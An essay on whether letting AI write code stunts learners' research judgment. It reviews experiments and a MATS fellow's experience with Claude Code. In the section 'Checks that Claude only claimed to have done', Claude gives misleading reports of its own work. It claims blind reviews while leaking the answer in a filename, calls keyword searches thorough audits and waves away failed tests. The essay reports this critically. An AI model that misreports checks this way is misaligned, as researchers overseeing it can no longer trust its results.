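|---|---|---|---|
| All AI users | 92% | 77% | No |
| AI delegation | 78% | 60% | No |
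| Progressive AI reliance | 88% | 54% | No |
| Iterative AI debugging | 124% | 37% | No |
| Generation then comprehension | 96% | 132% | Yes |
| Hybrid code and explanation | 96% | 105% | Yes |
| Conceptual inquiry | 88% | 100% | Yes |

The AI group's 77 percent happens to be close to the 75 percent in Goedecke's example, which requires a third more tasks. At the speeds in the trial, AI users could have completed only about 9 percent more.

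A fast agent could reverse this. If an agent did both tasks in ten minutes, its user would need to learn only 40 percent as much as a hand coder to match the hand coder's learning per minute. The four people who delegated everything scored 60 percent as much as the hand coders, so at that speed they would learn more per minute.

However, quiz scores are only a rough measure of learning, because participants might have known some of the answers beforehand. Nobody took the quiz before the tasks, and 38 of the 52 had already used asyncio, Python's standard library for asynchronous programming. If participants would have scored 30 percent at the outset, the hand coders gained 35 points and the AI group gained 20, so the AI group learned 57 percent as much, not 77 percent. The four who delegated would have gained only 9 points, or 26 percent as much as the hand coders, and would fall behind them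 even with the ten-minute agent.

The rule also assumes that people learn as much from each new task as from the last. Someone who uses the spare time for more Trio tasks of the same kind will soon learn less from each, though switching to a different library may prevent this.

### Knowing a library and judging research

InfoQ quotes Tom Smykowski objecting that the trial measured how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. This objection matters less for newcomers to research, because most of their work is learning new things. A fellow who has an agent write all the training code for a model will probably learn less about the training library than one who writes it by hand. The trial is good evidence for this part of the claim that delegation removes learning.

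The trial did not measure research taste, because participants did not choose a problem, design an experiment or decide whether to believe a result. In the debugging questions, participants knew there was a bug to find. The fellow in the flattery experiment has a chart that looks right and no hint that anything is wrong, and someone could know every function in a library and still trust that chart. The argument also depends on implementation teaching taste, which the trial cannot show. Perhaps knowing a library well makes people quicker to suspect code that uses it, but Shen and Tamkin did not test this.

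### Later experiments, some with coding agents

Nobody seems to have repeated the trial exactly with a coding agent. The closest study is *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a web page for a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only general syntax help and short snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users built more complete games in less time.

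The students then answered questions about their own code. When shown two snippets that did the same thing, agent users picked the one from their own program 59 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, while chatbot users picked correctly 96 percent of the time. Agent users were also worse at saying what a piece of their code was for (63 against 86 percent). But the two groups were about equally good at predicting how a change to the code would affect the page's behavior (74 against 75 percent).

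Finally, the students added features to their games with only the limited chatbot to help, and the groups did not differ significantly. Agent users had more complete programs to build on but understood them less, and Balepur and colleagues' analysis suggests that these effects roughly canceled out. A fellow might similarly extend an agent's experiment successfully without understanding it, because the agent had built it well. Balepur and colleagues did not test whether students learned skills that carry over to other work, which they point out is different from understanding one's own code. Their agent also ran on GPT-4.1, which is much weaker than the models fellows now use.

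Developers can produce working code with AI without being able to explain it. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers add features to an unfamiliar program with GitHub Copilot's agent. Performance and understanding matched for eight. Of the other two, one wrote code that did well on the tests without being able to say how it worked, while the other gave a clear account of code that did badly. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the agent caused these mismatches.

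*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested something closer to what an overseer does, though with a chat assistant. Each of 35 participants wrote one short program by hand and another with AI, then searched both programs, and a third they had never seen, for faults the researchers had planted. Participants found 88.5 percent of the faults in their handwritten code, 80 percent in their AI-assisted code and 66.9 percent in the unfamiliar code. Because everyone worked under all three conditions, differences in ability between people are unlikely to explain these results.

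AI cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to about 14 and a half. The search for faults took only half a minute longer after using AI, but people missed more of them. Five participants said that their own mistakes while programming had taught them where to look, which supports Shen and Tamkin's explanation. People also found faults by remembering the original code, which would not help them with a different program. They said they recognized 59 percent of the faults they found in their handwritten code this way, compared with 34 percent in the code they wrote with AI.

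Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in understanding between working with AI and without it. An experiment that small could easily miss a difference the size of the one Shen and Tamkin found.

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to beginners. The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of coding courses who knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React. They had 90 minutes to build a course-scheduling application. A third worked without AI. Another third used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code and participants could add it to their program with one click. The last third had the same tool, but before adding a block of code they had to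 explain to another AI model how it worked, and try again if the explanation was poor.

Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and planted the same kind of fault in everyone's program. The fault let a student appear to enroll in a course, but the course disappeared when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

| How people built the program | Repaired the fault without AI |
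|---|---|
| By hand | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| With AI, no restrictions | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| With AI, explaining the code before adding it | 16 of 26 (62%) |

Sankaranarayanan chose at random which participants had to explain the AI-written code, so this experiment is better evidence than Shen and Tamkin's patterns that engaging with such code preserves understanding. The patterns reappeared among participants who could use AI freely. The six of them who repaired the fault had asked for an average of 4.2 explanations each, compared with 0.4 among the rest.

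The comparison with hand coders is less reliable because they had met only 42 percent of the application's requirements when time ran out, so they probably had less code to search. The program gave no error message, but participants knew that courses were disappearing and had to find out why. The fellow with the flattery chart, by contrast, would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

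## Learners tested without AI after practising with it

Most of the programming experiments lasted less than two hours and tested people on code they had just written. Researchers have also studied people who practised with AI at school, at work or for programming contests, some for months or years, and then measured what they could do without it. In some of these studies, people who had practised with AI did worse than people who never had it. In others, they kept part of what they had gained.

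*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took a closed-book exam without computers. Each exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted toward students' grades.

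The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Some had only their textbooks and notes, while others also had one of two chat programs built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The first worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and usually gave the answer when asked. The second was a tutor that was instructed to give hints but never the full answer. Its instructions also included the correct solution and a teacher's list of common mistakes.

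| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutor raised them by 127 percent. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than students who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as them. The 17 percent gap was 5.4 points out of 100, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 points, calculated from the standard error that Bastani and colleagues report.

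Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning in both AI groups. The tutor group scored more than twice as high in practice as students without AI but learned no more. Students who had used the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor overestimated their exam performance. A training program that asks fellows whether they are learning from work with an agent may get equally unreliable answers.

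### Copying answers

The chatbot could have harmed learning by teaching students wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right 51 percent of the time. Most of its errors were in reasoning, and the rest were in arithmetic. If students had learned the faulty reasoning, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems the chatbot got wrong, but there was no clear sign of this.

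The more likely explanation is that students copied the AI's answers. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" The AI's arithmetic slips also lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although high-school students should have been able to catch the slips. They apparently didn't read the solutions closely enough to notice, which is a small piece of evidence about checking as well as learning.

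A second set of experiments rules out wrong answers from the AI as the cause, because it had the correct solutions. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults online for the three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes. About half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they practised. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three test problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

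| Experiment | Solved: after AI / without AI | Skipped: after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group than in the group without AI. In the second experiment, the researchers instead decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took before practising. The gap in correct answers between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained statistically significant.

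Liu and colleagues also conclude that AI makes people less persistent, reasoning that skipping a problem is a decision to stop trying. This would matter for research, where a fellow may need two days to find out why a result looks odd. The evidence for it is weaker than that on correct answers. In the second experiment, which was the largest and had the better design, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = 0.239). The difference was significant in the reading experiment, but that analysis included only 168 people. Skipping also explains only part of the lower scores. In the second experiment, people who had practised with AI solved about 79 percent of the fraction problems they attempted, compared with about 83 percent for the others. Someone who gives up on a fraction problem when nothing depends on it may still persist with a project they care about.

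People's later scores were related to how they had used the AI. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. As in the Trio trial, participants chose how to use the assistant, so these differences may partly reflect who chose each use. People who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent for people who had no AI. Neither group practised with AI, so the people who declined to use it were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. The test before practice did not detect this, perhaps because it consisted of three easy problems.

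### Skill that lasted when the tool failed

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) gives the best evidence in the other direction. It studied 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a company that sells business software. A chat took about 40 minutes, largely spent working out what was wrong. The company gave 1,636 of the workers an AI tool at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The tool suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best workers.

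The tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average, and helped newcomers most. Workers who had used it for their first two months did as well as workers with more than six months of experience and no AI. Those results alone don't show that workers learned anything, because they might do better only while they receive its suggestions.

However, the tool sometimes failed for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. One outage began when an engineer overloaded the system while testing it. The outages could be used to test workers' own skill because workers did not choose when they happened and could not prepare for them. An outage might even affect someone who had just logged in but not a colleague who had logged in earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the length of chats during large outages with the length of chats before workers first got the tool.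 If workers had only been relying on the suggestions, their chats should have taken as long as they did before the tool arrived. If their own skill had declined, the chats should have taken longer.

Workers' chats during outages of the AI tool were about 15 to 25 percent shorter than before it arrived, and the improvement grew the longer workers had used it. Those who lost the tool a month after getting it were not much faster than at the start, while those who lost it after three months were. Only workers who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the beginning improved this way. Those who often ignored the suggestions showed no gain during outages, even after long access.

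The outage estimates are imprecise because outages were rare. They may also be inflated by chance or by easier questions during outages, since chats were only about 10 to 15 percent shorter than before when the tool was working, and it would be strange if workers were faster without help than with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure how long the outage chats lasted but not whether the worker solved the customer's problem, and they did not report these results separately for newcomers. There is fairly good evidence that workers in general kept some speed, but only thin evidence that beginners became better at diagnosing problems.

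Two experiments with students also found benefits that remained when they worked without AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it in a supervised room, with or without AI. Students who had used AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it, and they kept that lead a week later. Contractor and Reyes attribute part of the gain to students with AI spending less time writing and more time looking for information.

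The other experiment, at the University of Minnesota, tested whether law students who used AI to pull together legal materials would struggle to apply the rules alone afterwards. They did better than students who had worked without AI, which Daniel Schwarcz says surprised the researchers (*Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, American Arbitration Association). According to Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026), the tasks were more structured than much legal work, and the effects of relying on AI for years are still unknown.

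In both experiments, the AI did work that the later test did not measure, such as composing sentences, which left learners more time for the material that was tested. In the mathematics classes, the chatbot did the reasoning that the exam measured. Whether delegating code harms a fellow's research judgment may depend on which kind of work coding resembles. If coding is mostly a way to get results, delegating it gives the fellow more time to think about them. If people learn to doubt results by writing the code, a fellow who delegates it is more like the students who asked the chatbot for the answer.

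### Competitive programmers over several years

None of these studies followed learners for more than a few months. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Song Yao, a professor of marketing, used the records of 10,419 people who practised between 2018 and 2025 on Codeforces, a website where members solve programming problems and enter contests that rate them against one another. Yao linked some of them to the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams of three, and the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school students. Contestants reach both finals through qualifying rounds and compete in person, under supervision and without AI.

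Codeforces does not record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. Someone who pastes in an AI's solution will often succeed on the first attempt, but if the solution fails, they may not understand the code well enough to fix it quickly. Yao therefore combined three measures into one score: how often people solved a problem on the first attempt, how few attempts they needed, and how rarely they tried again within 30 minutes of a failure.

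Good programmers might also solve more problems on the first try. But before AI tools existed, more highly rated members were slightly less likely to show this pattern, so skill alone doesn't seem to produce it. AI use doesn't fully fit the evidence either, because practice had begun to change before the main tools appeared. The difference between people who joined before and after AI was also largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest, where AI should have helped most. The score probably partly reflects AI use, but nobody knows how much.

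Among the 5,283 members who had not reached either final, those who scored one standard deviation higher gained about 18 fewer rating points on average after ChatGPT's release. The difference is modest, about 6 percent of the average gain of 300 points. The association was strongest among people who had started competing after AI tools arrived and close to zero among those who had started well before. It was not significant among the 1,407 finalists, although the data can't rule out an association nearly as large as in the non-finalists.

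The result was different in the university finals, where nobody could use AI. Among finalists who had started competing after AI tools arrived, those whose practice had shifted further toward the AI pattern were on slightly higher-scoring teams. A shift of one standard deviation was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved than the same shift was among people who had started before AI, against an average of 4.8 problems solved. The estimate comes from 67 people, and the three members of each team share one score.

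Yao attributes the difference to selection. People who let AI replace their practice fail the qualifying rounds, so the finalists are mostly people who used AI to practise better. The open website includes both groups, so the losses are visible there. This explanation fits both results, but others might too. Finalists train with coaches, teammates and well-chosen problems, which could protect them from harm however they use AI.

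To limit other differences, Yao compared people who had the same rating before ChatGPT and checked the results within groups who had started at about the same time. For the university finals, Yao compared contestants from the same university. These steps cannot remove unrecorded differences, such as motivation. The study also excluded people who had stopped practising, and finalists were more likely than others to stop (43 against 34 percent). When Yao loosened that rule as far as possible, finalists with the AI pattern also gained significantly less. Yao calls the contrast between the two groups suggestive. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so the ratings may partly measure how well people use AI. Only the finals test them without it.

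If Yao is right about selection, studying a training program's successful graduates would tend to hide any harm from AI, because those who had learned least would be missing from the sample.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the AI supplied | Time spent practising | Reward | Measure without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Full answers or hints | Four class sessions | Grades for practice and exam | Similar problems, the same day |
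| Liu and colleagues | Full answers on request | About 10 minutes | Fixed payment | Similar problems, at once |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested replies | Months | Bonuses for speed and solved problems | Length of chats during outages |
| *When the Scaffold Stays On* | Unknown | Years | Ratings, medals, job prospects | Team score in a supervised final |

The tool seems to matter a great deal, since most of the harm disappeared when Bastani and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. But hints may not be enough to produce a gain. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help within mathematics software used by more than 6,000 middle-school students. A week later, the most promising results came from students who had AI help and had to master each exercise before going on. Their gains were only marginally significant and were concentrated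 in material they had practised.

Copying also affects learning differently depending on the work. The support workers who followed the AI most closely learned most, while the students who asked it for answers learned least. A worker who sends a customer a suggested question sees whether it helps to find the fault, and can ask it again the next day. A student can't use the solution to one equation to solve the next without understanding the method. The support tool also made no suggestions in 30 to 40 percent of chats even when working normally, so workers kept practising without it.

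A fellow who delegates an experiment to an AI agent gets some help that carries over to later work and some that doesn't. The agent's script for loading data may be reusable, like a good question to ask a customer. Its method of scoring flattery is more like the solution to one equation, because the next experiment will need a different measure. A wrong measure also won't be apparent from the chart, whereas a customer would object to a bad question.

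Incentives probably explain some of these results, but they can't explain all of them. Liu and colleagues gave participants no financial reason to learn. The Turkish students had a reason to learn because the exam counted toward their grades, but the practice problems counted too, and students could earn marks on those by copying. A fellow faces a similar conflict when a program rewards a finished paper after 12 weeks. The support workers earned bonuses for results whether or not they had learned anything, yet they still seem to have learned.

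The longer studies look more favorable to AI, but they differ from the short ones in too many other ways to show that time is the reason. Learning from suggestions may be slow. The support workers showed little benefit after one month, so a ten-minute experiment would have missed any later benefit. A short experiment could also miss harm that builds up over years. The clearest evidence of harm comes from a better test than the clearest evidence of lasting benefit in a workplace, because Bastani and colleagues marked whether students could solve problems, while the outage study recorded only speed.

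### The setting closest to a fellowship

None of these studies tested whether people could choose an experiment or recognise when to doubt a result. Participants did not choose the problems, and the examiners already knew the answers to the mathematics and contest problems. The studies are therefore better evidence on whether delegating work to AI stops people from learning than on whether it makes them lose research judgment.

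Of these studies, a three-month trial with patent lawyers by the economist David Autor and colleagues is the most like a research fellowship. It lasted about as long as a MATS fellowship, and its participants were professionals of differing seniority whose work has no single right answer. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the main task was to use an inventor's notes, drawings and a first claim to write further claims, which define what the patent covers, and a detailed description of the invention. The lawyers then criticized and edited sample patent texts. Of the tasks in these studies, finding weaknesses in a finished document is the closest to doubting a result, although the lawyers knew they were supposed to look for weaknesses.

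According to the newsletter The Signal, the trial included 133 lawyers at 11 American firms. Those with AI wrote better drafts while they had it, and juniors gained the most. On a later task without AI, the AI group still outperformed the control group by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. Senior lawyers accounted for this advantage, with a lead of 0.45 standard deviations.

When tested without AI, junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than juniors who hadn't, but they were more likely to do either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think AI may have sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others, and that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can gain lasting skill from working with AI. The number of juniors must have been small, so the split is uncertain. If it is real, fellows are at greater risk, because these juniors already had legal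 training, while some fellows arrive with no background in machine learning. The juniors matched the seniors while they had AI, so a partner who read only their assisted drafts would have had trouble telling which juniors were learning.

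## Alignment fellows and beginners whose agents write the code

The patent lawyers' trial resembled a research fellowship, but Boyd Kane completed an actual one, at MATS from January to March 2026, and had Claude Code do all the coding. Kane had no doctorate or formal research experience and had never used a GPU, the kind of processor that researchers rent to train language models. Kane had programmed before but had little practice running machine learning experiments, which is the practice that delegating the coding takes away.

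Kane's mentors were Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. Kane later wrote up the experience as advice for future fellows. Other fellows start with as little background. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* is by an applicant who had no machine learning experience to put on a résumé but won a place with OpenAI's safety team for autumn 2026.

### Two agents or four

Kane settled on running two Claude agents at a time, each on a completely different experiment, and sometimes added a third or fourth for a small job such as drawing a chart. When Kane tried running four full experiments at once, all of them had critical logical flaws, because Kane could not keep them all in mind well enough to supervise the agents.

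By then, waiting for results was no longer the main limit. Kane had at first left experiments running overnight, but then realized that 32 processors working for half an hour cost the same as 2 working for eight hours. Using more processors at once helps when a researcher wants to try many settings side by side, though it does not speed up a single long training run. MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week for computing, and Kane and a teammate asked for $3,000 more.

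With less time spent on coding and waiting, Kane's attention became the main limit. People who argue that faster work makes up for learning less from each experiment assume that a fellow can still follow what each one did. Kane could follow two experiments but not four. Someone who had run many similar experiments might manage more, since fewer details would be new.

### Checks that Claude only claimed to have done

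Kane thinks Claude is very good at quickly writing code that works, but also "really sneaky about hiding bugs". Most of the examples concern scientific procedure, not programming.

| What Kane wanted | What Claude sometimes did |
|---|---|
| A check that a dataset showed a certain trait | Searched for words associated with the trait without reading the responses |
| A blind review of two datasets | Gave the reviewer the name of the trait |
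| A judgment on each of 150 responses | Looked at fewer than a tenth of them |
| An interpretation of a test passed in two cases out of four | Dismissed the two failures as probable noise |
| A summary of a dataset's quality | Put a green check mark beside the number of rows and played down the fact that the responses were missing |

The blind review was meant to work as follows.

1. Claude takes two datasets, one that should show a trait and one that should not.
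2. It gives them to a second agent that does not know what the trait is.
3. The second agent reads the data and guesses the trait.
4. A correct guess is evidence that the first dataset shows the trait clearly.

Claude often gave away the answer in the second step. In Kane's example, it asked the reviewer which behavior appeared systematically in a file called "examples-of-sycophancy". The filename named the behavior, which is an AI model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, so the reviewer could answer correctly without opening the file. Claude could explain how blind review works, and it often reported that it had done one.

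Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blind reviewer names the trait 90 percent of the time when the data show it and 5 percent of the time when they don't. A correct guess then multiplies the odds that the data show the trait by 18 (90/5). If the file name contains the answer, the reviewer names the trait about equally often in both cases, so a correct guess leaves the odds roughly unchanged. A fellow who read only the review's conclusion would not know whether the reviewer had been blind.

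The incomplete audits are less absurd, since checking a sample is often reasonable. In the flattery experiment, one training reply in ten stopped mid-sentence, and someone who carefully read 15 of 150 replies would miss the problem about one time in five. But Claude sometimes only searched for keywords, and it described a glance at the data as a thorough audit. Kane read the data and found responses that barely showed the trait, or that talked about it instead of showing it. A fellow who trained a model on such data might conclude that flattery does not spread to factual questions, even though the model had seen hardly any flattery.

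Kane used Claude Opus 4.6 and then 4.7. Newer models may make these mistakes less often, and Kane did not try other companies' models on the same tasks. But Kane said the behavior closely matched what the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had described, so Kane's prompts were probably not the only cause.

### How Kane caught the errors

Reading the data by hand exposed the bad datasets. Kane used a small script that displayed training conversations in color in the terminal, and says the reading would not have happened without it. Raw data files are unpleasant to read, and a fellow who has a confidently worded summary from an agent can easily justify skipping them.

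The mentors caught errors of a different kind. Every Thursday, Kane and the teammate had just under an hour with them to present their experiments, discuss the results and plan the next week. The mentors could object to an experiment's logic from the slides, without reading the code. Kane sometimes learned in these meetings that a full day's work had been "doomed from the start", and found this soul-crushing but very educational. Kane recommends adding sample prompts and training data at the end of the slides so that mentors can also notice bad data. Between meetings, Kane answered the mentors' messages quickly, because a message from them often meant that they had a few minutes free to comment on the work.

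Other fellows helped Kane avoid poor project choices. Over dinner, Kane learned that other people were already pursuing two promising ideas. An agent could not have found this out, because the work was unpublished. This fits Collins's finding that scientists get much of what they need by talking to one another.

Kane mildly regrets not keeping a log of mistakes. Some errors in setting up experiments recurred, although Kane felt sure each time of not repeating them, and Kane had to rerun otherwise sound experiments because of them. Kane also realized only quite late in the program that Claude's unscientific behavior was a consistent problem rather than a series of flukes. A log might have revealed that pattern earlier.

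### The comparison nobody can make

Kane's agents made errors that a supervisor had to catch, and Kane, a fellow with almost no machine learning background, caught some serious ones. This counts against the strongest version of the fear, that people who have never built such experiments by hand cannot recognize a broken one. But Kane could already program, two experienced researchers looked at the results every week, and nobody knows how many errors all three missed.

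We can't tell from Kane's account how the same person would have developed by writing the code. Kane might have learned sooner which set-up mistakes matter, or might have spent most of the 12 weeks learning to use a GPU and finished with two experiments. Working with an unreliable agent may also teach suspicion. Kane discovered that a review labeled blind can be worthless, which is useful for a future overseer of AI to know. Someone who did every step personally would have had less reason to learn that.

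Fellows' working conditions also vary. Kane's team spent about five of the 12 weeks exploring possible projects, while Kane's impression is that most teams spend two at most. MATS says that some mentors focus on a project's broad framing and others on technical details. A fellow whose mentor skips the details could use the same agent as Kane and catch far fewer of its errors. Kane is one fellow from an earlier cohort, and MATS's *Summer 2026* page announced a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

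### The case for leaving all the code to AI

BlueDot Impact advises beginners to leave all the coding to AI, which is the opposite of what one might conclude from Kane's troubles. The advice is meant for a research sprint, a short project of about 30 hours. That is too little time to learn both engineering and research, so a beginner should focus on one skill, which in a sprint is taste. People practise taste by choosing experiments, forming hypotheses worth testing and revising their intuitions when a result surprises them.

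The timetable of ARENA, a London course that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety, supports this reasoning. ARENA spends its optional first week on the basics of neural networks alone. With roughly six hours of work per teaching day, that week takes about as long as an entire sprint, so a beginner who learned the basics first would finish the sprint without having tested anything.

Beginners may also avoid AI for bad reasons. Sam Dower, who wrote the advice, used to feel guilty about asking a model to code an experiment, as if it were cheating. But readers of the finished project will care about its depth and clarity, and won't be impressed that a human wrote the code. Dower also thinks coding with AI is a skill beginners need to practise, since models will remain faster than beginners at coding and the most productive researchers already use them.

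This is a good case for delegating the code, but not for Dower's suggestion of checking it just by questioning the model that wrote it. Claude gave Kane confident descriptions of audits and blind reviews that it had not properly done, so such questioning could make a beginner more confident without improving the experiment.

Better checking need not take much time. Reading 50 of a model's answers at half a minute each takes 25 minutes, or 1.4 percent of a 30-hour sprint. In the flattery experiment, a fellow who compared those answers with the script's scores would probably find a "Yes, but" that it had counted as agreement. The fellow could do this without writing any code, and would be practising the skill the sprint is supposed to train.

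Lack of time is also a weaker argument for having AI write the code when projects are longer. A MATS fellow who works 480 hours has 16 times as long as someone on a sprint, and could spend 30 hours building one experiment by hand, which is about 6 percent of the program. BlueDot Impact allows for this, saying there is a time and place for writing all of one's own code.

### Nanda's conditions

Neel Nanda also wants juniors to use language models extensively. In a July 2025 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, he said that anyone entering a field without them is making a mistake. His interviewer, Wiblin, said Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers by then. Later that year, Nanda wrote that his MATS fellows had become strikingly better within about six months, and he attributed much of the improvement to better language models.

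Nanda attaches conditions that depend on what the code is for.

- When the main benefit of a task is the experience, as in a coding course, beginners should write the code themselves and use a model only as a tutor, "because otherwise you won't understand it".
- When they start using an unfamiliar library, they should first try to write the code and turn to a model when they get stuck.
- When they just want something done and will never build on the code, they can leave it to an agent.
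- When they care about the quality of the code, they should use an editor with built-in AI, which makes it easier to read what the model has written.
- When AI wrote most of the code for a key experiment, they should rewrite that experiment by hand before publishing it.

The last condition is a much stronger check than asking for a summary. Someone who rewrites the scoring script for the flattery experiment has to decide what counts as agreement, and will see that the two versions give different scores. The condition also focuses hand-coding on the few experiments that support a paper's claims. If the fellow copies the agent's logic, however, the second version will repeat the error.

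Nanda expects newcomers to begin with up to a month of basics, during which they build a small language model from scratch and code the field's core techniques themselves. After that, they should do short projects, using AI heavily. After each project in the first few weeks, he recommends spending at least an hour reviewing what went wrong and what to do differently. Kane's missing log would have served a similar purpose.

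Nanda and BlueDot Impact therefore disagree less than they first seem to, since both would let AI write the code for a quick exploratory project. But Nanda adds a period of hand-coding before such projects and a check before publication, while a sprint participant may have done no hand-coding and may publish the result to find the next opportunity.

Some of these conditions no longer match practice. In September 2025 Nanda called Claude Code "tempting but bad for learning" and recommended it for first drafts and throwaway work. A few months later Kane was using it for everything. Nanda had warned that his advice on language models would go out of date quickly, and agents have improved a lot since. Better code weakens the case for rewriting experiments to check for errors, but it doesn't affect Nanda's reason for having beginners write code, which is that they need the experience to understand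 it.

Nanda's conditions come from his experience as a mentor, and he did not compare fellows who followed them with fellows who did not. His observation that fellows had improved also lacks a comparison. Better tools can improve fellows' output without improving their own ability, as the junior patent lawyers' results suggest.

### What MATS and ARENA have measured

There seems to be no systematic survey of how much coding alignment fellows delegate to AI and how their judgment develops. In winter 2023–24, before coding agents were in common use, MATS did ask fellows how much they had improved. On a ten-point scale, the average fellow reported gaining 1.35 points in research taste and 1.53 in depth of technical skill. If later cohorts answered the same questions, MATS could see whether fellows who delegate feel that they learn less. Such self-assessments are unreliable, however, as the Turkish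 mathematics trial showed.

Mentors' ratings would be better evidence. *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis of MATS admissions data, says mentors' evaluations of fellows looked essentially the same across cohorts 6.0 to 9.0. Cohort 6.0 took place in 2024, and 9.0 was Kane's, so this period includes the spread of coding agents. This seems to conflict with Nanda's impression that fellows had become much better. Mentors may have raised their standards as everyone's output improved, or better tools may have hidden a decline in fellows' own skill. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the analysis is unsigned, so it deserves some caution.

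MATS also gives standardized assessments of research taste and technical implementation to applicants for its empirical research track. If fellows repeated these without AI at the end of the program, MATS would learn how much they had improved, but not how much they would have improved by coding more themselves.

ARENA surveyed 26 people before and after its course in May and June 2026, in which they built models and reproduced published results. Their average confidence in building a small language model from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2 out of 10, and their confidence in building one common type of reinforcement learning agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6. People now hand this kind of work to AI. Participants also listed training in working with coding agents among the additions they most wanted, so they apparently saw no conflict between learning to build models themselves and learning to delegate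 that work to agents.

Participants were less satisfied with the week on designing evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can or will do. They got less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track, and some wanted clearer guidance on how to tell a strong evaluation from a weak one. The flattery experiment is one such evaluation. A program can verify that a model runs but not that a test is good, so people can spend weeks of a course on hands-on coding and still be unsure whether an experiment measures what it should.

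A research manager at MATS makes a similar criticism in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. The course's exercises are small and have correct answers that automatic tests can check, whereas researchers have to direct their own coding with language models and decide what to test. The manager would replace the exercises with a week of training in research tools, including coding with AI, followed by four one-week research projects. The proposal's fourth week could be spent contributing to shared software, because the manager sees taste in software as a growing concern now that language models write so much of it.

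In the discussion below the proposal, someone who had completed both ARENA and MATS agreed that working through the exercises had not noticeably improved their research. They thought that agents now make it fairly safe to ignore many of the details in the exercises, and that the hard parts of research are taste, experimental design and asking the right questions. Coming from someone who did the hands-on work, this is evidence against the claim that implementation teaches taste. But exercises with known answers lack much of what Kane met in a real experiment, such as bad data and flawed logic that no automatic test would flag.

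An ARENA staff member replied that it is hard to know what participants would have achieved otherwise. They expected research projects to teach more than the exercises if everyone had first learned the course material, but noted that people struggle to work through it alone. The manager agreed that this comparison is central to the dispute and hard to measure. These accounts come only from people connected with a few programs, and mentors at others, such as Anthropic Fellows, LASR Labs and SPAR, may have had different experiences.

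### Mentors in an open-source apprenticeship

*Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a more systematic study from a related field, examines how AI is changing Google Summer of Code. The program pays newcomers to contribute to open-source software under the guidance of volunteer mentors. It has worked with more than 1,000 organizations since 2005, and some newcomers later return as mentors.

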